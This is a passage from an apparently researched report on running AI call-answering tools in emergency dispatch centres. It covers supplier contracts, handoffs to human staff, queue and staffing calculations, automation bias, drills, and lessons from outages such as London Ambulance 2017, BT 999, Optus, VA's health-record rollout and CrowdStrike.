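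The agency should therefore store each version as a complete set under a single number, and test the whole set after restoring it. A fixed collection of recorded calls that includes the ones that exposed the fault works well for this. Many language models vary their wording from one run to the next, so the results need not match word for word, but each call should go to the same destination as before. Sixty calls would be too few, because by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 5% even if the test found no errors, and 5% was the rate of the fault in the example.

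### What the contract has to secure

Most of this depends on rights that a city can obtain cheaply before it signs and may not be able to obtain at all during an emergency. A contract for a hosted tool should include these terms:

- **Fixed version.** The supplier names the version in use, including any model it rents from another company, and changes nothing without 30 days' notice and the city's written consent. It may make urgent security repairs sooner if it reports them the same day.
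- **Way back.** The previous version stays available for at least 90 days after each change, with its prompts, thresholds and data formats, and the supplier restores it within an agreed number of hours at any time of day.
- **Retirement.** The supplier gives a year's notice before withdrawing a version, so that the city has time to test the replacement and take it through a gate.
- **Control.** City staff can hide the output or divert the calls without the supplier's help, and the city pays no penalty for doing so.
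- **Records.** The city can download its call logs, recordings and settings in a usable format, during the contract and for a fixed period afterwards.
- **Warnings.** The supplier reports any fault that it finds at another customer within a day, since one update can fail everywhere at once.
- **Removal.** When the contract ends, the supplier deletes the city's data, takes away its equipment by a fixed date and does not reinstall anything without written permission.

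A small county may lack the bargaining power to get all of these. A supplier that rents its model can't promise a year's notice if the model's owner gives it only six months. In that case the county should at least insist on control of the diversion and on its own records, which the supplier can easily grant, and treat any unannounced version change as a reason to suspend the tool.

In 2025, Evanston, Illinois, needed the last of these terms. The city had 19 licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety. In August it told the company to switch them off and gave 30 days' notice that it was ending the contract, after a state audit found that Flock had given US border agents access to Illinois drivers' data. The Evanston RoundTable, a local newspaper, reported that the company took down most of the 18 fixed cameras by early September and then put them back up without the city's permission. The city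 formally demanded that Flock remove the cameras and covered them so that they could not record passing cars.

The Evanston dispute shows that a city can order a tool switched off and still lack control over the equipment. Evanston could cover a camera on a pole with a plastic bag, but that would not work for a hosted model that keeps receiving callers' voices. A city's technical staff should therefore be able to cut the connection from their own side and check that no more audio is leaving the building. The dispute concerned privacy and the right to end a contract, so it doesn't show how quickly a supplier would respond to a technical fault.

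## Returning the work to human staff

Once a tool is turned off, staff have to do its work, and the centre may have too few of them or they may be out of practice. The difficulty depends on how much work returns at once. A centre that manages handoffs of single callers well can still fail when the whole service falls back to staff, because all the calls then arrive together and without the notes that the tool attaches to each handoff.

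### What should trigger a handoff

An answering tool can use four signs that a caller needs a person, and each misses some emergencies.

| Trigger | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Callers who clearly say "fire" or "not breathing" | Callers who use ordinary words, or whose words the software mishears |
| Low confidence | Callers whose request is unlike those the tool knows | Callers whom the tool misunderstands with high confidence |
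| The caller's request | People who know they can ask | People who don't know, or can't find the words |
| Silence | People who can't speak, or whose sound has failed | Callers with a television or a crowd in the background |

San Diego County's tool transfers callers to a person if they ask for one, if it classifies the call as an emergency, or if it is unsure. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that the tool considers the caller's whole statement instead of listening for keywords. That could catch "he's gone a funny colour", which contains no alarming word. But staff cannot test the tool on every possible sentence, whereas they can test a list of keywords in an afternoon. A centre can use both methods, with a short list of words that always send the call to a person regardless of the tool's assessment.

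A confidence trigger needs a threshold below which the tool hands calls to staff. Suppose 1,000 calls to a non-emergency line include 20 emergencies. With a threshold of 0.7, staff receive 150 calls, including 16 of the emergencies. With a threshold of 0.9, they receive 400 calls, including 19 of the emergencies. The higher threshold finds three more emergencies and adds about 17 hours of staff time, at four minutes a call. Most centres would accept the extra work if they had the staff. Both thresholds would miss the twentieth emergency, which might be a report of a gas smell that the tool classified as a billing question with a confidence of 0.95.

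Callers in Norfolk, Virginia, can ask for a person by saying "I want to speak to an agent", according to WVTF. A frightened caller may not think of that phrase, so the tool should also accept "operator", "help", a request in another language, or any key press. Its first sentence should tell callers that they can ask for a person.

Silent callers also need a person, and five seconds is a reasonable wait before the tool connects them to one. The centre needs a rule for ringing back silent callers who hang up, because a ringing phone can give away someone who is hiding.

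### What the person needs to know

The person taking over needs to know the caller's number and location, how the system obtained the location, the caller's own words, why the call was handed over, and what advice, if any, the tool has already given. Staff lose time when this information is missing. In Britain, the telecoms company BT answers 999 calls and passes each caller to the right emergency service, normally with a location. When BT had to use a backup system without automatic locations for a day in 2023, control-room staff had to question callers to find out where they were. This had a considerable effect on the length of calls, according to the UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024).

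A neat summary can also mislead. If a caller says the woman next door is screaming and the tool writes "noise complaint", a hurried call-taker may go on to ask about noise. Staff should see the transcript beside the summary, ask "What's happening now?" before anything else, and confirm the address.

Staff also need to know who is in charge. Police1 reports that some San Diego County dispatchers worried they needed the AI system's permission to send a deputy. The division's commander acknowledged that the agency could have explained the system better to its staff.

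### When nobody is free

San Diego County's tool can answer every non-emergency call without a wait, but callers it can't help, and those who ask for a person, then queue for a 911 dispatcher. Figueroa reports an average hold of 128 seconds on one Tuesday in March 2026, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. A comparison of two days is weak evidence of an improvement, and two minutes is still a long wait for someone whose emergency the tool has not detected.

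A tool that talks to everyone at once can also flood the people behind it. If a storm brings 30 calls in a minute and the tool hands off a third of them, ten callers reach perhaps three free call-takers almost together. The centre should decide in advance how to sort them:

1. Callers with a suspected emergency join the 911 queue, ahead of all other handoffs.
2. Everyone else keeps the place they would have had if they had queued for a person from the start.
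3. Once a minute, a recorded message asks waiting callers to press a key if someone is in danger.
4. If anyone has waited two minutes, the system alerts a supervisor, who can call in staff or ask a neighbouring centre to take calls.
5. Callers whose business can wait may choose a callback, and a person checks the callback list every quarter of an hour.

The tool should not take back a caller it has handed off just because the queue is long. The caller was handed off because the tool could not handle the call or because the caller refused to use it.

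### How fast a queue grows

Suppose a centre gets 120 calls an hour on all its lines, each lasting 4 minutes. The tool takes 40 of them, and seven staff answer the other 80. One person can answer 60/4 = 15 calls an hour, so seven can answer 105. The queue changes each hour by

calls reaching staff − (number of staff × 60 / minutes per call).

| Situation | Calls reaching staff per hour | Calls staff can answer per hour | Change in the queue per hour |
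|---|---|---|---|
| Tool working | 80 | 105 | No lasting queue |
| Tool fails, CAD still works | 120 | 105 | +15 |
| Tool fails, staff on paper | 120 | 70 | +50 |
| Tool and CAD restored | 80 | 105 | −25 |

If only the answering tool fails, staff keep their normal screens and the queue grows by 15 calls an hour. If the same fault takes down computer-aided dispatch (CAD), they write everything by hand. At 6 minutes a call, each person answers 10 an hour, and after three hours 150 callers are waiting. Once the systems return, the queue shrinks by only 25 calls an hour, so it takes another six hours to clear.

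Even six hours to clear the queue is optimistic, because somebody has to type the paper records into CAD. Staff answered 210 calls in the three hours, and entering the records at two minutes each takes seven hours. If one of the seven people does only this until it is finished, the queue takes about ten hours to clear.

The calculation also does not account for calls arriving unevenly. Even with the tool working, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives about a 41% chance that a caller finds all seven people busy. In a long outage, some callers give up, which shortens the queue, while others call repeatedly.

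Answering 911 calls first keeps most emergencies out of the queue. If 50 of the 120 calls an hour are 911 calls, staff working on paper can answer all of them and 20 others, so the whole backlog builds up on the non-emergency line. But if 2% of callers on that line have an emergency, as in an earlier example, about three of the 150 people waiting need urgent help. At 20 seconds a caller, one person could ask all 150 "Is anyone in danger?" in 50 minutes.

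With ten staff instead of seven, the same failure would be a minor problem. Working on paper, they could answer 100 calls an hour, so only 60 callers would be waiting after three hours, and staff would clear that queue less than an hour after the systems returned. The three extra people look idle on a normal day, so cutting their posts seems an obvious way to save money.

### How savings remove the fallback

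Neither San Diego County nor Norfolk has announced staff cuts, and Norfolk's 911 manager told WVTF that the tool would not replace anyone. But both have many vacancies, and an agency can lose its human fallback if it stops trying to fill them.

Norfolk's operators handled about a third fewer non-emergency calls in the first week or so with the tool. In August, 16 of the centre's 83 posts (19%) had been vacant. If non-emergency calls make up half of the operators' work, the drop reduces their total work by 17%, nearly enough to offset the vacancies. A council looking to save money could cut the 16 vacant posts without dismissing anyone, and answering times would hardly change until the tool failed. Norfolk has a fallback for now, because the manager said a typical shift has enough people for both the emergency and non-emergency lines.

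San Diego County's tool kept almost 20% of non-emergency calls away from dispatchers in its first week. The line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, so if the tool failed, dispatchers would have to take about 240 to 360 more. At four minutes each, those calls would add 16 to 24 hours of work a day, enough for two to three extra people on eight-hour shifts. A centre with spots for 115 dispatchers could probably find them.

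The county is also creating a team of ten people to answer non-emergency calls from home. Figueroa reports that these jobs pay less and require shorter training than a dispatcher's, and that they will fill 10 of the 17 vacant dispatcher posts. The team should help if the AI tool fails, provided the team's own phones and software still work. But its members aren't there to answer 911 calls, so they would be little use in a surge of emergencies. The county expects the tool and the team together to divert nearly half the calls on the line. If one network fault stopped both, 600 to 900 calls, or 40 to 60 hours of work, would return to the dispatchers each day.

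The tool costs $150,000 a year to run. A budget office comparing that with the salaries of vacant posts will see a saving, because the accounts have no line for the value of having staff to fall back on. A centre can keep the staff and still benefit from the tool by giving them work they can drop at once. In the example, seven people could answer calls while three reviewed recordings or trained recruits, and the three could be back on the phones within minutes.

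### London's New Year outage in 2017

London's ambulance service lost its dispatch system at 00:30 on 1 January 2017, its busiest night of the year. Staff had trained regularly on a paper system with the same triage questions on a card index, whereas in 1992 the service had removed its paper records. The night shift also had extra clinicians and technical staff, and the medical director was on site.

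The cause was an upgrade 18 months earlier that stopped the database from properly emptying its store of deleted records. Under heavy use, managing that store took up all the computer's resources.

The London ambulance service could not keep up with New Year calls on paper. It normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6:00, or about 125 an hour, but at New Year it regularly gets more than 2,500, or over 400 an hour. Staff focused on finding the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to the NHS advice line. Neighbouring ambulance services could give only limited help because they were busy too. The London service then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them, but it still sent the ambulances where they were needed.

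Technical staff restored CAD within 90 minutes, but the control rooms took another four hours to return to normal because staff had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming in. Staff worked on paper for about six hours in all, according to London Ambulance Service.

One patient died after a delay. The patient was conscious and breathing at the time of the first call, and there weren't enough ambulances to send one immediately to every call of that priority. The call handler stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient suddenly got worse. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. The reviewers thought the volume of calls and the manual system may have delayed treatment, but left the coroner to determine the effect of the delay. They found no other significant harm to patients and credited the additional clinicians with spotting patients who got worse while waiting.

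### The planned outage that April

On 26 April London Ambulance Service switched to paper to install overdue fixes overnight. Tests during the installation showed that the update had not fully worked, so technical staff restored the previous version, one of the levels of rollback described earlier. The control rooms stayed on paper until 13:30. The service reports no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances, no diverted calls and no safety incidents.

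Low demand overnight explains part of the difference, but staff also coped on paper during a working morning. Outside the small hours, London averages about 235 calls an hour, almost twice its usual night-time rate but little more than half the New Year rate. The service had also chosen the date, warned its partners under a revised procedure, and practised on 21 and 22 February, when managers checked the paper forms as staff filled them in. Readers cannot tell from the published account how much planning, practice and lower demand each contributed.

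Experience with paper was probably not enough on its own to prepare staff for the New Year failure. They had been through ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, eight of which had no reported impact, but there were too few staff to write down 400 calls an hour. NHS England's review found that the contingency plans were not robust enough for the busiest night of the year.

### Three failures with different fallbacks

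Each of the following failures had a fallback, on paper or in a second system, that fell short for a different reason. The air traffic figures come from the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), and the BT figures come from the government's review and Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024). Optus, an Australian phone company, commissioned a review from the executive Kerry Schott, and the press reported her findings in December 2025.

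| | UK 999 calls, June 2023 | UK air traffic, August 2023 | Optus emergency calls, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An error in a server's configuration file | One flight plan that the software could not process | A firewall upgrade |
| When the operator knew | BT raised the incident after 38 minutes | At once, from an alarm | Senior teams knew after more than 13 hours |
| Fallback | A second call platform | Staff typing in flight plans | Another route through the network |
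| Why it fell short | The first attempt to switch failed | Too few people and terminals | Engineers did not redirect the calls first |
| Duration | 10.5 hours | 7 hours of flight restrictions | Almost 14 hours |
| Effect | 12,392 callers failed to get through | Disruption for over 700,000 passengers and others | More than 450 of about 600 calls failed |

BT's fallback made matters worse at first. From 06:24 its system was cutting off some callers, and at 07:31 staff tried to move everyone to the backup platform. The move failed, and for the next 79 minutes nobody in the country could reach 999. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, blamed poor instructions and a team unfamiliar with the process. It also found that the backup platform lacked the capacity for foreseeable demand. An operator with a partly working service should therefore move a few positions to an untested backup first,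 and the rest only when those work.

The UK government's provisional count of affected callers, which covers the people BT rang back, is 9,641. Ofcom later investigated and found 12,392. There were no confirmed reports of serious harm.

BT did not tell the emergency services until 08:01, and by then their control rooms had noticed a worrying drop in calls. Such a drop can be a sign of failure, and a centre that uses AI to answer calls should treat it as one. If a tool normally hands off 20 calls an hour at random times, the chance of no handoffs in half an hour is e⁻¹⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. An alarm for too few handoffs is easy to set up and doesn't have to analyse what callers said.

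The Edge Singapore reports that Optus had no automated safeguards to detect failing emergency calls within minutes, although customers had told its call centres about the problem early in the day. According to RNZ (2025), ordinary calls took another path through the network while emergency calls failed. Anyone who tested a phone by ringing a colleague would have thought emergency calls were working too, so a test has to use the same path as an emergency call.

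Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists ten mistakes from the review. Two of them involved the same simple step, redirecting traffic before engineers isolated the firewall. The work plan did not clearly include this step, and the chosen procedure omitted it. Phones are also meant to switch to another company's network for emergency calls, but many did not, and TelSoc reports that the review left open why.

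Two deaths have been linked to the outage. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet decided the case.

In the air-traffic failure, the backup computer ran the same software as the main one, so when it received the same flight plan it shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 for the system in a busy period. No safety incidents resulted, because managers cut the number of flights to match, from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 30 an hour at 13:00, but an emergency centre can't limit the calls it receives in this way.

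The air-traffic company estimated that replacing 80% of the system's capacity with manual work would take about 200 more staff for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. The failure cost roughly £75–100 million. Even if the extra staff had prevented all of that loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The company also expected more typing errors, and the reviewers agreed that manual cover on this scale was not justified. A call centre that lost a tool handling a third of its calls would have a far smaller gap to fill.

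Delays in getting help prolonged the failure. The engineer who had to restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff waited more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which then found a solution in about 30 minutes. A dispatch centre could set a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, after which staff ring the supplier even if they think they are close to an answer.

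### Relying on the tool too much

Even a fully staffed centre may respond badly if its people have come to rely on the tool. Automation bias leads people to overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Both groups had the same instruments. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

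Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong.

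Neither experiment involved emergency calls, but if dispatchers behave similarly, they will be slow to notice when a triage tool stops showing prompts, and the centre will start its fallback late. A "tool off" message on every screen and practice calls in which the tool is set to give wrong prompts would help.

### Whether people lose the skill

Loss of skill is a different problem because it appears when the tool is absent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations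 before and 22.4% of 648 after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. It calls the result an early signal and notes that the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the result. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution.

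A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% after giving it up. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards, but the rates before and after were about the same once adjusted for differences between patients.

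The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be close in size to the Polish drop, although the two studies counted different growths. The tool also made little difference to experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a small loss.

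A call centre can test how well its staff work without a triage tool by hiding the tool's output on a random 5% of calls and comparing the results with the baseline. The Polish study needed about 700 examinations in each period to detect a fall of six percentage points, so a small centre would have to add simulated calls. An answering tool poses a different risk, because staff still take the difficult calls but get less practice at routine ones. Recruits who join after the launch may never have learned the routine work, so they should spend part of their training on it.

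### A drill programme

Drills give staff practice and tell managers how long the work takes without the tool. The frequencies below are a starting point.

| Drill | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Paper forms at a quiet hour, announced | Each shift, twice a year | Minutes per call; essential fields left blank |
| Tool off at a peak hour, announced | Each shift, once a year | Length of the queue; time to answer 911 |
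| Tool off without warning | Twice a year, on a shift drawn by lot | Minutes until people are answering every call |
| Refresher training without the tool | Every three months | Emergencies recognised in simulated calls |
| Reconciliation | After every paper drill | Time to finish; forms with no matching record |

After London's New Year outage, one review recommended an average of 2.5 planned CAD shutdowns a year, so that each of the five shifts would work through one every two years. It called five a year "generally unsustainable". The service nevertheless planned to take every shift through a paper exercise in 2017. Diverting an AI phone line is much easier than shutting down CAD, so a centre can practise it more often. San Diego County's staff practised this during testing. The tool answered calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, and staff took the line back after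 each session.

Peak-hour drills matter most, because London's paper system worked on an ordinary morning and failed at New Year. NHS England's review recommended planned shutdowns, where possible, as part of preparing for New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival. The centre in the capacity example could limit the risk by keeping the drill short. With seven people on paper, a half-hour drill leaves 25 callers waiting, and staff clear them within an hour. Bringing in five more people would prevent the queue, since 12 people can write down 120 calls an hour.

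A drill can't test whether staff notice the failure, find the forms and know whom to ring unless it comes as a surprise. A centre should try an unannounced drill only after every shift has passed an announced one. The supervisor and a reserve team know about it beforehand, and the supervisor ends it if 911 answering times exceed a fixed limit or a real major incident begins.

Agencies need to prepare the paper forms as carefully as they prepare the staff. London Ambulance Service gave staff laminated cards listing the minimum fields to complete, and made duty managers responsible for checking the forms during an outage. Reviewers also asked for regular refresher training for ambulance crews, because a control room working on paper depends on what crews report. Every form should carry a printed number that crews copy onto the patient's record. London's forms lacked that link during the 2011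 failure, and reviewers were still recommending it in 2017.

Reconciliation is easy to leave out of a drill because the emergency seems to be over. Staff should enter open incidents first, then look for duplicates from people who rang twice or reached another agency, and confirm where each vehicle is. The number of forms used should equal the number of records entered plus the number of forms staff cancelled. Somebody also has to trace callers who never got through. After the 999 failure on a Sunday, BT rang back the people it had identified and gave the police the details of those it couldn't reach. This took until the following Wednesday, and 253 people had still not been reached.

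The centre should then redo its staffing calculation with the measured times. If calls handled on paper take 7 minutes in a drill instead of 6, seven people can answer only 60 an hour, the queue grows by 60 an hour, and full cover takes 14 people instead of 12. A centre that can't find the two extra people needs an agreement with a neighbouring centre to take the calls it can't answer, and the neighbour should join the next drill.

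## Moving from the first places to wide adoption

In the pilot, the supplier's best engineers were available, staff were often willing to use the tool, and reviewers heard most of the calls, but later sites get less of all three. An agreement with a neighbouring centre also becomes less useful once that neighbour uses the same tool, because one fault can stop both centres at once.

### What later sites get less of

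As a rollout expands, senior leaders soon run out of time to give each site. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been replacing the health-record system in its hospitals, and its deputy secretary visited all 13 sites that switched in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage* (2026). VA plans to switch 26 more in 2027, and he can hardly give each the same time.

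Audit coverage also falls when an agency adds sites without adding reviewers. Suppose reviewers in a pilot listen to all 250 calls a day that a tool answers, which takes 12.5 hours at three minutes a call. Ten such sites would need 125 hours a day, or about 16 full-time people. If the agency spreads the original reviewers evenly across the ten sites, they hear 10% of the calls. A fault that affects only one site, such as a street name that the tool always mishears, might cause one error a day there. Reviewers who heard every call would catch it on the first day, but at 10% they take ten days on average, and by then ten callers have received a wrong answer. The agency can avoid much of this delay by reviewing every call at the newest site for a month and sampling calls at the older ones.

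Savings may not grow with the number of sites either. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, warns that saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees up a useful block of time. A tool that saves three minutes on each of 40 calls saves two hours, but if seven people share those calls, each gains only about 17 minutes, three minutes at a time. If planners multiply the two hours by the number of sites and cut posts in the budget to match, later sites will be short of staff.

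### Which results carry over

| Pilot result | Does it carry over? | What the new site should do |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults found and repaired | Yes, with the same version and settings | Rerun the recordings that exposed them |
| Share of emergencies that the tool catches | Partly; accents, languages and types of emergency differ | Replay local calls, then count live ones |
| Share of alerts that are right | No; it depends on how common emergencies are | Recalculate with the local share |
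| Links to CAD and the phone system | Only if the equipment is identical | Test at the volume of the busiest hour |
| Waiting time after a handoff | No | Measure it on every shift |
| How often staff follow the tool | No | Log it from the first day |
| Work saved | No | Compare with the site's own baseline |

The third row is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. As with the Bergen stroke model, a larger share of alerts are false where emergencies are rarer. If a tool catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of other calls, 27% of its alerts are right at a site where 2% of calls are emergencies, but only 8% are right at a site where 0.5% are.

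Willing pilot sites also tend to make a tool look better than it will elsewhere, as the energy trials showed, so a new site should give their results less weight than its own. If a pilot handled 300 emergencies without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. A new site that counts each pilot case as a quarter of a local one starts with the equivalent of 75 and needs 225 of its own, also without a miss, to reach the same bound. At five emergencies a day, that takes 45 days instead of the 60 it would take without the pilot data. The choice of weight is a judgment, and a site with a different CAD system or many callers in another language should give the pilot less weight, or perhaps none.

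A receiving agency should ask the pilot site for:

- the version number and settings, with a note of anything that has changed since the pilot;
- counts of emergencies and misses by type of caller, since percentages hide small numbers;
- every fault report, suspension and rollback, including those that turned out to be false alarms;
- the number of extra staff during the pilot, and how many of them worked for the supplier;
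- the conditions in the gate, and any that the tool failed;
- an hour with a shift supervisor, without the project manager or the supplier in the room.

The pilot agency may withhold its fault reports because it is proud of the tool or bound by a confidentiality clause. If it does, the new site should treat itself as a first site.

### Veterans Affairs: the first sites sent errors to the others

The VA's rollout of a new electronic health record system involves ordinary software rather than AI, but auditors have documented it for longer than any AI tool in public safety. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, told lawmakers in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026) that the first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. VA paused the rollout in 2021 to fix problems there, then added four sites between March and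 June 2022. It halted further launches in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system still fell short. The one exception was North Chicago, which launched in March 2024.

One early fault sent thousands of doctors' orders to a queue that staff could not see. The VA Office of Inspector General reports that reviewers found 149 adverse events for patients, 2 involving major harm, 52 moderate and 95 minor. The supplier, Cerner, had not told users that the queue existed. In December 2021 VA's health administration rated the risk as major, frequent and very difficult to detect, yet the next site opened three months later. In June 2022 the programme's director told inspectors that the remedy was complete, but inspectors checked the queue that morning and found that it was not.

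The second fault affected hospitals that had not adopted the system. Columbus, Ohio, switched in April 2022 despite known pharmacy problems. Inspectors who went there to examine a prescription backlog found a national problem, a coding error that was sending wrong medication and allergy data from the new sites to hospitals still on the old system. Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that about 250,000 veterans who had used both kinds of hospital were at risk of receiving a drug they should not take, and that the watchdog linked the system to one death.

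Programmers corrected the code within a week of discovering the error, but the patch did not fix the wrong data already sent. The Hospitalist reported that records for about 120,000 patients were still wrong nearly a year after VA learned of the problem. VA had dropped a request for corrected data because it expected the bad entries to expire. Nobody had tested the data after it arrived, according to FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*.

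Starting small therefore contained only part of the harm. Halting the rollout at five troubled sites, instead of continuing to all 170, probably spared many patients, but those five were connected to all the rest. A dispatch pilot can have the same weakness. If a tool in one district marks an address as dangerous in a record the whole region shares, crews from every district will act on it. Before launch, the agency should list every system that receives the tool's output and check a sample of records in those systems.

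VA expanded the system in 2022 without waiting for repairs. The record since launches resumed in April 2026 is better but incomplete. VA now installs one standard build because it traced many of the early problems to sites that had modified the system themselves. Harris reported that later sites had no critical or high-severity test findings. According to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026), VA's deputy secretary says there have been no critical patient-safety issues since the 2026 launches. The deputy secretary also says that prescriptions now transfer with over 99.9% accuracy, though that could still mean nearly 1,000 errors per million prescriptions.

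Those are VA's own figures. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November, notes that the four Michigan hospitals are generally meeting their targets, according to VA's data, but a survey of users is unfinished. By then, VA had introduced the system at nine more sites, in groups about two months apart. It had yet to fully implement 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations, and in August it still had no plan for an independent assessment of the system in live use.

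MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 600 findings from the Michigan review concerned training. A congresswoman entered into the record a letter in which VA doctors and dentists alleged six deaths. A senior executive of Oracle, which bought Cerner in 2022, said the company had not found its system to be the root cause of any incident after the 2026 launches, though reviews still under way might find otherwise. In Oliverio's *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (2026), a former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems. None of these claims has been settled.

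VA has also become more dependent on its supplier. In August 2026 it raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to nearly $27 billion and extended it to 2031, and members of Congress complained that nobody had told them beforehand. FedScoop's *‘I’m not here to declare victory’* reports the reasons VA and Oracle gave: the system must serve 195,000 simultaneous users instead of 85,000, it needs about 190 connections to other systems instead of 60, and Oracle is keeping work that VA had planned to take over. A county has the most bargaining power before the pilot, when it can still walk away, so that is the time to fix the price for later sites and schedule the handover of training and support to its own staff.

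### ERAM: two centres that could go back

ERAM is the system that American controllers use to manage high-altitude air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to install it at 20 centres by the end of 2010, replacing a 40-year-old system called HOST. It chose Salt Lake City and Seattle as the first live sites. The main account of what went wrong is the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012).

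Controllers began with runs of four to eight hours at quiet times, then worked up to 48-hour weekend runs and finally to continuous use. ERAM sometimes attached one aircraft's flight data to another, and controllers had to retype the data while managing traffic. Both centres had critical failures in late 2010, and Seattle went back to HOST until engineers supplied an emergency repair. In November 2011 Salt Lake City had another failure and used its old backup for several hours. The FAA then moved both sites to an earlier version of ERAM. While testing a repair, engineers found another critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year and could have brought down one or more of the centres preparing to switch.

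Here, starting small worked largely as intended. The worst failures occurred at two of the 20 centres, both centres could return to a working system, and the hidden defect came to light before most centres depended on the software. Keeping HOST running cost about $1.4 million a month, or some $62 million over the programme's 44-month delay. It also required technicians and instructors, who were retiring.

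The FAA was less willing to wait for repairs. In early 2011 its independent assessors found 17 hazards and judged ERAM not ready for national use, but managers declared it ready. Late software and objections from a group that included the controllers' union stopped the expansion, and managers and the group agreed on 117 issues to address before it went ahead. The inspector general also found that senior programme officials had suppressed bad news, and that an early milestone gave false confidence because it meant only that a site could use ERAM for a few hours. An agency that reports how many sites are live should also report how many hours a day each site relies on the tool.

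Early sites were also easier than later ones. In 2013, 11 centres used ERAM full time, while New York, Washington, Atlanta and Miami still depended on HOST. AINonline (2013) describes those four as much more complex than the rest. All 20 centres were using ERAM by 30 April 2015, according to Avionics Today (2015).

| | Veterans Affairs | ERAM |
|---|---|---|
| Live sites when expansion stopped | 5 of about 170 | 2 of 20 |
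| Return to the old system | The first sites kept the new one | Both sites went back when it failed |
| Did the small start contain the harm? | Partly; wrong data reached other hospitals | Largely |
| Did expansion wait for repairs? | Not in 2022; from 2023 to 2026, yes | Only after outside pressure in 2011 |
| Delay | Three-year halt | 44 months in the 2012 plan; longer in the end |
| Extra cost | Contract ceiling up by nearly $17 billion, partly for added work | $330 million, with a risk of over $500 million |

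### One fault in many agencies

Both programmes moved site by site, but even when agencies adopt a tool one at a time, a faulty update sent to all of them can make it fail everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. The file made the company's software look for a 21st item of data where the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing item crashed Windows. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble for months because none had used the 21st item. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers.

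CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The outage affected both Aurora, Colorado, and neighbouring Denver, which might each have expected help from the other. Aurora's CAD went down at about 10:30 p.m., some 20 minutes after the release, and came back at about 2 a.m. Denver's 911 centre returned to full operation at 6:10 a.m., according to Denver7.

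During the CrowdStrike outage, authorities in roughly half the states heard from their 911 centres about problems with computer-aided dispatch (CAD), Communications Daily (2024) reported, and New Hampshire's 911 service had trouble statewide. Phoenix answered calls but recorded the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*. The City of Portland briefly took calls manually and had its CAD back by 6 a.m. Many centres coped because calls still came in, staff could record details by hand, and the worst disruption came overnight.

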